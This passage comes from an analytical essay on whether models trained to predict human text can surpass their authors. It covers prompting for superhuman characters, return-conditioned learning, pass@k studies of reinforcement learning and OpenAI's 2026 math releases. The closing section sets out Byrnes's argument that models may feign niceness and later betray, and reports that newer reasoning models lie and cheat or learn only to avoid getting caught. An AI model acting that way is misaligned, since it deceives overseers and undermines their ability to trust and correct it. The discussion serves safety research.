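The taxonomy has no experiment on skill discovery, and its design would make one difficult because every correct answer comes from a network of facts that the researchers wrote in advance. In all three experiments, the simulated authors collectively had the facts needed to answer every question. The model could therefore outperform each author, but it had no opportunity to go beyond what a patient reader could put together from all their writing.

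Zhang and colleagues limit their claims about their chess result in a similar way. They expected people worried about superintelligence to cite it, and they say that denoising "does not offer any evidence" that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of a human expert. They also say they have evidence only that the model removes errors, not that it reasons abstractly in new ways.

The way temperature works supports them. Changing the temperature raises every move's probability to the same power, which never changes the order of the moves. A move to which the model gives a low probability becomes even less likely as the temperature falls, however strong the move is. ChessFormer 1000 can play a whole game that none of the players it learned from could have played, because it avoids their scattered blunders for dozens of moves in a row. But if it predicts those players accurately, each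 move in the game is one that many of them would have made.

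## Asking for a character more able than anyone in the data

A user could describe a more able speaker in the prompt, hoping for an answer that no author in the training data would give. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested that a future model, given the line "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively", might conceivably continue with a valid proof, even if no one in the training data could have found one. (The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers.) The commenter thought a model might extrapolate this far if such a proof could plausibly appear on the internet one day.

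### What could follow the Riemann prompt

To predict the next line, a model has to allow for the different sources that the prompt could have come from. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a continuation and $s$ a possible source, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid s, x), \qquad P(s \mid x) \propto P(s)\,P(x \mid s).$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. A source gets a high weight if it produces a lot of text and much of that text resembles the prompt. Each source contributes continuations in proportion to its weight. To predict accurately, a network has to come close to the result of this calculation, though it needn't carry it out explicitly.

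The Riemann prompt could open many kinds of text besides a genuine proof. The table gives an invented breakdown, by origin, of 1,000 texts that begin with this line.

| Source | Texts | What follows the line |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with a mistaken proof | 550 | Confident algebra with an error in it |
| A story about a mathematician | 250 | A scene, perhaps with a few impressive formulas |
| A hoax or a joke | 150 | Deliberate nonsense or a punchline |
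| Someone testing a language model | 49 | More of the test, such as another instruction |
| A mathematician with a genuine proof, writing in the future | 1 | A valid proof |

Suppose the model would always write a valid proof when continuing the text as a genuine proof. At a temperature of 1, it would still produce one only once in a thousand attempts, because it would rarely continue the text that way. More mathematical skill wouldn't raise that rate, because the model already succeeds whenever it continues the text as a genuine proof. A low temperature would probably lower the rate by favouring continuations typical of an amateur.

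As the model writes, its own output also changes how much weight it gives each possible source of the text. If the third line contains an elementary mistake, the source is almost certainly not a genuine proof, and the rest will probably resemble an amateur's work even more closely. A long run of correct and original steps would have the opposite effect.

If one continuation in a thousand contains a valid proof, someone who can reliably check proofs could sample 1,000 and have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But this works only if the model can write the proof. If it can't, giving the genuine source a weight of 100% would only make the output look more like such a paper.

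### Adding evidence to the prompt

A user can make the genuine source more likely by adding details. Suppose the prompt also includes the web address of a leading mathematics journal, and that this address is 50 times as common in genuine proofs as in the other texts. The odds of a genuine proof rise from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. A second, independent detail of the same strength would raise the probability to about 71%.

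In practice the details are rarely independent, because a hoaxer who invents a journal reference will be willing to invent an endorsement too. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) attribute this difficulty to the fact that a user can condition a model on observations, such as a report that experts accepted a proof, but not on the proof's validity. They suggest using observations that a joke would be unlikely to match. For a supposed textbook, these could include its presence online on several dates other than April 1st, news coverage from reliable outlets, and cryptographically signed endorsements. Developers could also attach the true date and web address to every training text, so that a user could later ask for a text with a particular date and origin.

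Very unlikely observations create another problem, because the model may assign a higher probability to someone having invented them as a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can hide the invention from a capable model, since some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used to test code-breaking. Anyone who had the factors could prove it in one line, but a user who doesn't have them can't write that line in a prompt. Similarly, the first half of a valid proof would be excellent evidence that the second half is coming, but only someone who had made most of the discovery could write that first half.

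The model also has to treat the prompt as possibly coming from the future. A model whose training data ends before anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis could read a prompt dated 2040 as a genuine text from that year or as something a person wrote last year with a false date. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. They conclude only tentatively that the model took text about the future to be fiction, because it sometimes accepted the same article when the date was 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

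If a model always predicts text as if it were written in the present, the prompt can't bring out an ability that nobody alive could plausibly show. The model might have the ability and still predict a failed attempt. Training on texts in chronological order might help, since the model would then always be predicting text newer than anything it had already trained on.

Hubinger and colleagues also tried a similar request. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and the model wrote that, unfortunately, there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a respected research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The new heading changed the kind of document the model predicted, but the introduction didn't contain a solution.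 They tried each prompt once, on a model that was already post-trained, and adding the group's name didn't seem to work on the base model.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

If a prompt describes good enough work, a human may no longer be the most plausible author. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, leading grandmasters would most likely have played it, but by 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. As AI systems improve, the same should become true of other kinds of work.

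The model can infer that a superhuman AI wrote a text without having seen any such AI's writing, as long as it gives some probability to such an AI existing. Suppose it puts that probability at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that people alone produce a certain result this year at 1 in 1,000,000. If the AI would certainly have produced the result, a text containing it is 100 times as likely to have come from the AI as from people alone. If the AI would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of producing it, the two explanations are equally likely. So as requests become more ambitious, the model eventually treats an AI as the more likely author of the text.

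Asking for text by a superhuman AI removes the human ceiling in one sense, because the character is no longer a person. The model still has to predict what that AI would write, though. It can learn how Stockfish plays from records of Stockfish's games, but there are no records of a machine that has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model much less intelligent than the AI it is predicting won't reproduce the AI's output exactly. The AI character might confidently announce a proof and then make the mistakes an amateur would make.

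"Conditioning Predictive Models" advises against asking for a character more able than anyone in the data, since the model might portray an AI with harmful aims. It suggests instead describing worlds in which a powerful AI is less likely to exist, for example because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. The hope is that careful prompts can elicit anything that a group of highly capable people could do in perfect conditions within a reasonable time, such as five years, a level the paper calls "max human".

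This is the most they consider safe to request, and they don't argue that a model can't do more. It is also far above the ceiling that the original argument proposed, since no single author could match five years of work by an ideal team. But they give no experiment in which a model reached it. A prompt that begins "after five years of work, the team reported" presents the work as finished but contains none of its results. The model would have to produce those itself, perhaps by writing out the team's reasoning at length.

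### Asking a game-playing model for a record score

Games with scores let researchers measure what happens when a model is asked to do better than any player in its training data. In return-conditioned learning, researchers label each record of play with its return, the total reward the player went on to collect. They train a model to predict the player's next action from the situation and this label. To use the model, they set the label to the return they want and lower it as the model collects rewards.

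Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that this is also Bayes' rule. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of players in the data who choose action $a$ in situation $s$. With unlimited data, a model asked for return $g$ chooses that action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

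The fraction is greater than 1 for actions that led to the return $g$ more often than average, so the model chooses them more often than the players did. But if nobody ever achieved $g$, the fraction is zero divided by zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above the data "an extrapolation request" and notes that the training objective doesn't constrain the model's response. The Riemann prompt is also an extrapolation request.

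A model can do far better than the average attempt in its training data without exceeding the best attempts in it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a game in which the player has to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and open a door in a third. Players who moved at random succeeded 3.1% of the time. A transformer trained on 10,000 of these random attempts, each labelled with its outcome, succeeded 94.6% of the time when prompted with the label for success. A model trained to copy the same attempts without labels succeeded 1.6% of the time.

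The only author here was a random player, and the model did about thirty times better. However, the data already contained a few hundred successful attempts, and a model that copied only those did equally well, at 95.1%. The label had let the transformer imitate the player's successful attempts instead of its average one. Written text often carries similar labels, such as a prize, a high exam mark or publication in a good journal, so a language model could improve in the same way. But nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the data contains no successful proof to imitate.

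Chen and colleagues also asked for returns above the highest in the data. On some Atari video games, such as Seaquest, they report that the transformer was "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But the play in the data was weak, because it came from a program that was still learning. In the main test, the transformer scored 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. A model that copied the same data without labels scored 2.1. The result is evidence that a model can go a little beyond weak play, but not that it can surpass an expert.

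A higher target score doesn't always produce a correspondingly higher result. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a network on records of a simulated walking robot run by two controllers, one expert and one mediocre. On a scale where the expert scores about 100, a target of 100 produced a score of 70, while a target of 110 produced 105. Whatever the target, the network's results matched one of the two controllers. Raising the target from 100 to 110 therefore switched the network from imitating the mediocre controller to imitating the expert, without creating new ability.

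A high target can also make the model do worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action and a gamble. Suppose the safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, while the gamble gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the data who received exactly 1 had gambled, so a model asked for a reward of 1 always gambles and receives 0.01 on average. A prompt that asks for an investor who became a billionaire in one year could fail in the same way, because most such investors probably took an enormous risk and were lucky.

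*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that such failures arise when the requested outcome differs from the real goal, for example when the request is for a payment of exactly 1 but the goal is the highest average payment. When the two match, asking for success is a cautious way to improve on the players in the data. It may change their behavior too little, particularly if a player's actions have little influence on who succeeds.

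A lack of high scores in the data causes trouble even when luck plays no part in the outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a goal in the middle of a field and surrounded it with a ring where the agent lost points. The data came from a random walk, which usually lost more points in the ring than it won at the goal. Almost no record had a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. They did better with a denser reward that gave partial credit for getting close to the goal. They also did well on a small set of good but imperfect human demonstrations of a task with a pen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the method is "fundamentally limited" by the quality of the best records in the dataset.

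A model trained on records of games could outscore the best record by combining good parts of different ones, much as a language model might combine facts from different authors. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a two-move game in which the highest possible score is 2, but every record from the starting position scores 1. Those records are split evenly between the two possible first moves. The proof assumes that a model asked for an unfamiliar score falls back on its behaviour for familiar ones, so a model asked for 2 is equally likely to choose either first move, although only one can lead to 2.

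Newer work hasn't settled how models respond to targets higher than any result in their data. In a simple test in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), the Decision Transformer had difficulty choosing actions outside its data. Methods that also used a learned estimate of each action's value could choose actions that no player in the data had taken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a Decision Transformer is limited by its dataset.

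*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more favourable results for a diffusion world model, which predicts several future steps of a simulated task at once. Across nine tasks, the targets that led to better performance were usually higher than any return in the data. Setting an unrealistically high target can therefore help, but as the walking robot showed, it can do so by steering the model towards the best records it already has. To show that the model exceeded its data, researchers have to compare its score with the best score in the data.

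### Telling a model that it is an expert

The closest equivalent of a high target for a language model is an instruction such as "you are an expert physicist". An early demonstration made such instructions look very powerful. In *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, Van Buren (2023) asked ChatGPT a plain question about an experiment on light published after its training data ended, and got a vague answer. He then had GPT-4 write a scene in which Richard Feynman and Emmy Noether discuss the experiment at a whiteboard. The characters derived a formula and wrote a program whose plot closely resembled the published result.

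However, Van Buren wrote some of Noether's lines himself, using them to point out an error in the derivation, suggest looking at the light's frequencies, and propose a more realistic version of the experiment. He gave no such help with the plain question, so the comparison can't show how much the famous names contributed. The characters also reproduced a result that human physicists had already obtained.

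The effects are smaller and less consistent in controlled tests. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to act as an expert usually either improved its performance or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details about the character also affected performance, in some cases lowering it by almost 30 percentage points. Instructions designed to prevent this worked only for the largest and most capable models.

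One might expect that sensitivity if a prompt selects a kind of speaker, because a detail irrelevant to the question can still be more common among people who answer such questions badly. The model may also just be responding erratically to extra words, and the size of the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles. One prompt gave no role, one named a general expert in the field, and the other two used automatic methods to choose a more specific role. Roles helped most with requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where a good answer needs structure and a clear account of the risks. The model did better without a role on explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology, where short, plain answers were better. The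 paper concludes that roles mainly change the character of the answers and don't broadly improve ability.

The effects are probably small partly because developers have already trained chatbots to answer as a competent assistant, so adding the word "expert" changes little. Similarly, Karvonen's skill signal helped the chess model much more after random opening moves than from the normal starting position. An expert prompt should therefore help most when the text suggests a weak speaker.

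A large improvement from prompting would not by itself show that a character had exceeded its authors. Suppose the best human author scores 80% on a test, a model's default character scores 55%, and the same model scores 75% when told that it is an expert. The prompt has elicited ability that the default character didn't show, but the expert still scores below the best author. A score of 85% would exceed the best author's, though it could still come from denoising or from combining several authors' specialities.

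Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much ability a prompt can restore. An experimenter writes a series of prompts that describe more and more impressive work, measures the quality of the output for each, and stops when the quality no longer improves. To learn whether the prompts can also make a character more able than the people who wrote the training data, the experimenter needs to know how able those people were.

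Researchers could run such a test in chess by training a model on games between players rated below 1500, with both ratings at the top of each record, and then prompting it for a game between players rated 2500. They would compare its play with its play at a prompted rating of 1500. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would ensure that denoising at a low temperature couldn't explain the result. If the two were equally strong, the model would have treated the unfamiliar rating as the highest one in its data. If the 2500 character played like someone rated 1800, the model would have learned how play changes as ratings rise and continued the trend beyond its data.

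## What reinforcement learning changes

AI systems now appear to have solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. This doesn't settle what a model trained only to predict human text can do, because developers also train these systems on text written by other models and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that no human wrote.

### A correct answer that nobody wrote

Suppose everyone in the training text solves a certain kind of equation by the same long method and gets the right answer 60% of the time. A base model trained on this text uses the long method in 99.9% of its attempts. In the other 0.1%, it uses a short method from a different kind of problem. This method always works on these equations, though no author ever applied it to them.

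The short method never follows such an equation in the training text, so the prediction loss is lowest when the model gives that method a probability of zero. Further training on the same text makes the method rarer, and so does lowering the temperature.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. In a simple version, the model attempts many equations, a program checks the answers, and developers train the model further on its own correct solutions. All the short solutions pass the check, but only 60% of the long ones do. If the model learns to match the solutions that passed, each round multiplies the odds of the short method by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, the model uses the short method more often than the long one after 14 rounds, and more than 96% of the time after 20.

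Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal of this kind of training as making

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x, y)\,]\,\big]$$

as large as possible. Here $x$ is a problem, $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers, and $r$ is 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The authors' probabilities, which set the limit in Proposition 1, don't appear in the formula. This is the change of target that Silver and Sutton recommend.

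Human text still matters because reinforcement learning starts from a model trained on it and can only reinforce solutions that the model produces. If the short method had begun with a probability of one in a trillion, the model would almost certainly never have tried it, and the reward would have made no difference.

Training on text written by other models also removes the human limit. In distillation, developers train one model to predict solutions written by a stronger one. This is still next-token prediction, but the author isn't human. The web also contains a lot of chatbot text, so even a recent base model may have learned partly from the output of models trained with reinforcement learning.

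### What finished systems had done by late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has contained 43 problems since a correction in June 2026. A model may reason for up to a million tokens and run its own programs before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the company's current flagship model, claims a score of 98% and says the model "saturates" the tier, meaning the tier is now too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI reported this score itself, funded the benchmark, and has exclusive access to part of it.

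Even taken at face value, the score doesn't show that the model is better than the best human in each field. Every problem has a known answer, and Epoch estimates that a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics would need several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. Hardly any mathematician could solve such problems in every branch, so the score is consistent with what Abreu and colleagues call skill selection.

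Open problems are a better test of discovery because no author had the answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October 2026 with a much larger release from an internal OpenAI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and special cases for another 27%.

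About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check shows that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this.

OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, included a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

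The manuscripts without Lean proofs are less certain. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* relays a report that OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

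There are two other doubts about whether these results count as discoveries. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. And some of the problems in the October release are so specific that perhaps few people had ever tried them. If so, the fact that they were unsolved doesn't show that they were beyond human ability.

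Still, if at least the around 150 results with Lean proofs hold up, a finished system has made discoveries of the kind that Abreu and colleagues left outside their framework. That would be evidence against extending the ceiling argument to finished systems, but much weaker evidence about base models. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pre-training (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. A score for the finished system doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether the base model could have written any of the proofs given enough attempts.

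### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

Researchers study that last possibility with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

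Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving each problem in four-fifths of the test and no chance of solving the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

On a single attempt, the trained model looks much more able than the base model, but with more than 80 attempts, the base model solves more of the test. Reinforcement learning has made the model reliable on most of the problems, but the model can no longer solve the others.

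Researchers don't know $p$, so they usually sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers contains at least one correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 for that problem is 50%. The test score is the average over all the problems.

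Even finished systems can gain from extra attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an older OpenAI model called GPT-5 Pro solved six of the then 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. Across both runs it solved eight different problems, so its pass@2 score was 17%.

As with proofs sampled from the Riemann prompt, a high pass@k is useful in practice only to someone who can recognise the correct answer.

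### The case that reinforcement learning only makes models reliable

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Both versions got the same instructions, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

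The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, in at least one attempt. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

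To compare six training methods fairly, they then used each one to train the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 problems. They tested each version on 821 similar problems left out of training and on the standard MATH500 set.

| | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
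| Trained by six methods (range) | 23.8–28.1% | 67.0–69.7% | 73.5–75.6% | 96.4–97.4% |
| One method (GRPO), 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In the second row, the trained models and the base model are nearly tied at 256 attempts. Three of the six methods slightly beat the base model on the similar problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, but only by a handful of problems. The loss is clearer after longer training. After 450 steps, the model trained with GRPO could no longer solve about 5% of the similar problems that the base model could solve, a net loss of roughly 43 problems. These results better support the claim that training added very little at large $k$ than the claim that it always narrows what a model can do.

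A model could also get problems right at large $k$ by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case.

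Deciding what counts as valid takes some judgement. In one of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct examples, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the model reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel.

They also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, the base model gave these solutions a high probability, similar to that of its own most typical answers. This fits their view that reinforcement learning makes some of the base model's existing solutions more common, but two problems are a very small sample.

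By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, beat its base model at every $k$ measured. So small models can have more ability than reinforcement learning brought out. The experiment doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's own ability came from, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that there are too many possible texts to search at random. A program that learns Go from nothing can find good moves by chance because each position offers only a few hundred moves, but a language model can't find a proof by writing random tokens. It therefore depends on what it learned from human text to produce anything worth rewarding, and that knowledge also keeps its attempts close to familiar methods.

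The coding results are weaker evidence about base models because those experiments started from models that had already had some post-training. In the sample of coding problems the researchers list, the trained model also solved one that its starting model never did.

### Replies and newer evidence

A reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), accepts pass@k at large $k$ as the right measure and agrees that standard training may leave a model within its old limits. It attributes this to the choice of problems. When a problem is just beyond the model's reach, every attempt fails, so there is nothing to reinforce.

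GRPO shows this in its formula. It scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If all the rewards are 0, every attempt's reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would succeed at least once in only 8% of such groups.

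The reply is that training needs some outside structure before a model can learn anything new from rewards, and that a curriculum (a planned order of problems) can provide it. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is $0.5^{100}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$, so training on that problem alone would in practice never produce a reward. But the model completes a five-step proof about 3% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If practice on short proofs raises its success rate per step to 90%, it can complete 20-step proofs 12% of the time and learn from those. Once it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the 100-step proof 37% of the time.

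In this example, both sides of the dispute describe the same training. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but its chance of completing the whole proof has risen from a level that no number of attempts could make useful to better than one in three. Long problems therefore leave more room for reinforcement learning to create ability than the tests that Yue and colleagues used, where base models solved most problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a larger scale would overtake the base model. When they sampled 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight, the trained model's results at large $k$ improved slightly, though the base model still did better.

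Saying that an ability is "already in the base model" also means little unless the number of attempts is limited. Yue and colleagues point out that random tokens would eventually spell out any proof, given an astronomical number of attempts. Their claim is informative only because they tested practical numbers of attempts.

Results from finished systems show how quickly an apparent limit can move. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved more problems over 32 runs, but the gains shrank and the total seemed to be leveling off below 50%. All the available runs of all models together had solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that repeating them indefinitely would keep the total below 70%. Astra's reported score on the hardest tier is 98%. However, Astra's developers changed the prediction stage as well as the reinforcement learning, and some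 of the old limit may have come from the benchmark, since Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026.

If Yue and colleagues are right, and their result extends to the system that wrote OpenAI's manuscripts, then its base model could already have produced those proofs in some feasible number of attempts. Predicting text would then have supplied the ability to make discoveries, and reinforcement learning would only have made it dependable. The ceiling could still hold as a claim about average performance. Someone who thinks that base models can't make discoveries has to argue that reinforcement learning created the ability. The experiments on school mathematics don't show which view is right, because people can solve all the problems in them.

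### Tests that would isolate prediction

One clean test would give a base model problems that people solved only after its training data ended. The model would need to be trained only on human text, which in practice means text from before chatbots became common or text from which researchers had removed chatbot output. Many specialists should have tried the problems, and each problem should have a Lean statement that mathematicians have compared with the original.

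A base model might continue a bare statement of an open problem as an amateur would, so the researchers should prompt it with several kinds of document, without revealing whether the conjecture turned out to be true. They would then sample thousands of attempts at a temperature of 1 and check every one. The same model after reinforcement learning would attempt the same problems with the same number of tokens.

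A valid proof from the base model would show that prediction alone can lead to a result that no author had. Failure would be harder to interpret, because even if 10,000 attempts all failed, the success rate could still be above zero, though probably below 3 in 10,000. The test would also be expensive. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000, so 10,000 attempts of that length would cost $1 million to $10 million per problem.

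A cheaper test would be to train models only on text from authors of known, limited skill. This is already possible in chess, where researchers can start with a network like ChessFormer 1000, which learned from players rated below 1000. They could then train a copy by reinforcement learning, with wins as the reward, and compare it with the original on puzzles those players never solved.

The puzzles would have to be several moves long, because pass@k on single moves wouldn't measure skill. In a position with 30 legal moves, a model that moves at random will almost certainly find the right one at least once in 256 attempts. With five moves to find, there are $30^5$, or about 24 million, possible sequences, and 10,000 random attempts would find the right one less than 0.05% of the time. If the network trained only on games found such sequences within 10,000 attempts, and the network trained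 with reinforcement learning found them at once, reinforcement learning would have made an existing ability reliable. If only the network trained with reinforcement learning found them, it would have gained something that sampling couldn't bring out of the other.

The researchers would also need to know that the network was large enough to represent the skill, since too small a network may be why ChessFormer 1500 failed to improve on its players. They could train a third copy on Stockfish's evaluations, as Ruoss and colleagues did with a larger network. If that copy solved the puzzles and the one trained on weak players' games didn't, the size of the network couldn't explain the difference.

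## What each answer implies about where values come from

A base model can continue a text by a chemist who is trying to cure a disease or by one who is trying to poison a reservoir. The two characters may know the same chemistry but differ in their values, meaning what a character tends to pursue or avoid across situations. So a character can have a skill without the values of the people who usually have it, and a kind character may be bad at arithmetic.

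Whether a character's ability tells us anything about its values depends on why the ceiling on ability holds or fails. One might expect a character that owes all its skill to human authors to share their decency, or suspect that something inhuman is behind a character that surpasses them, but neither conclusion follows without that explanation.

### If the ceiling holds

If imitation can't take a character past its authors, a far more able system must have gained the extra ability in some other kind of training, which could also change its values. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that by default it will, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

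Byrnes argues that next-token prediction turns observations directly into behaviour, so a base model that has seen people write a certain word in a certain context will write it there too. People, by contrast, copy each other only when they have some motive. They may want to try skateboarding if a friend they admire takes it up, but be put off if someone they despise does. Byrnes thinks a model that copies human behaviour also picks up the human-like desires and habits underlying it, so he doubts that the niceness of current chatbots is merely a front.

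*Foom & Doom 2* uses made-up probabilities to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. In its example, a model asked for a difficult proof has a $10^{-50}$ chance of answering correctly before any training, 0.1% after the prediction stage, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Prediction doubles the probability about 156 times, feedback about 3 times, and reinforcement learning about 5 times, so prediction accounts for roughly 95% of the doublings.

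This way of counting favours whichever stage comes first, because many of the 156 doublings go into writing grammatical English and mathematical notation. The method also can't be applied to values. Raising the chance that a character lies from 1% to 60% takes only about six doublings, so a stage that adds little to a model's ability could still greatly change its values.

Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. Suppose the shares are 36%, 4% and 60%. Human raters can't distinguish the first two kinds, so training on their preferences removes the third and leaves the first two at 90% and 10%, still nine to one. Reinforcement learning on results then rewards success however it is achieved, so Byrnes expects the treacherous share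 to grow.

His evidence for that last step is partly theoretical and partly reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He acknowledges that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, which developers can presumably fix. He doesn't know whether better training could add competence without making models less honest.

The 2026 essay extends the argument to future systems. Byrnes claims that an AI can accomplish something very difficult only by imitating people who can do it or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result, which he calls consequentialism. A consequentialist algorithm tends to exploit any gap between its objective and what its designers meant. For example, if training penalizes only detected lies, the AI learns "it's bad to get caught lying" instead of "it's bad to lie".

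Byrnes then considers two possibilities. In the first, language models keep getting their ability mainly from imitation. He thinks they would then never get far beyond human knowledge, and another design would eventually replace them. In the second, developers find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first, but thinks both lead to ruthless systems unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

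People are a counterexample, since they pursue goals and have invented whole sciences without all being ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and credits human social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to write into a program. A commenter on the essay asked why a model couldn't learn both to invent and to have something like those instincts by imitating people. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process by which Joe learned it, or at least he doesn't think that imitation would carry over to a subject missing from the data.

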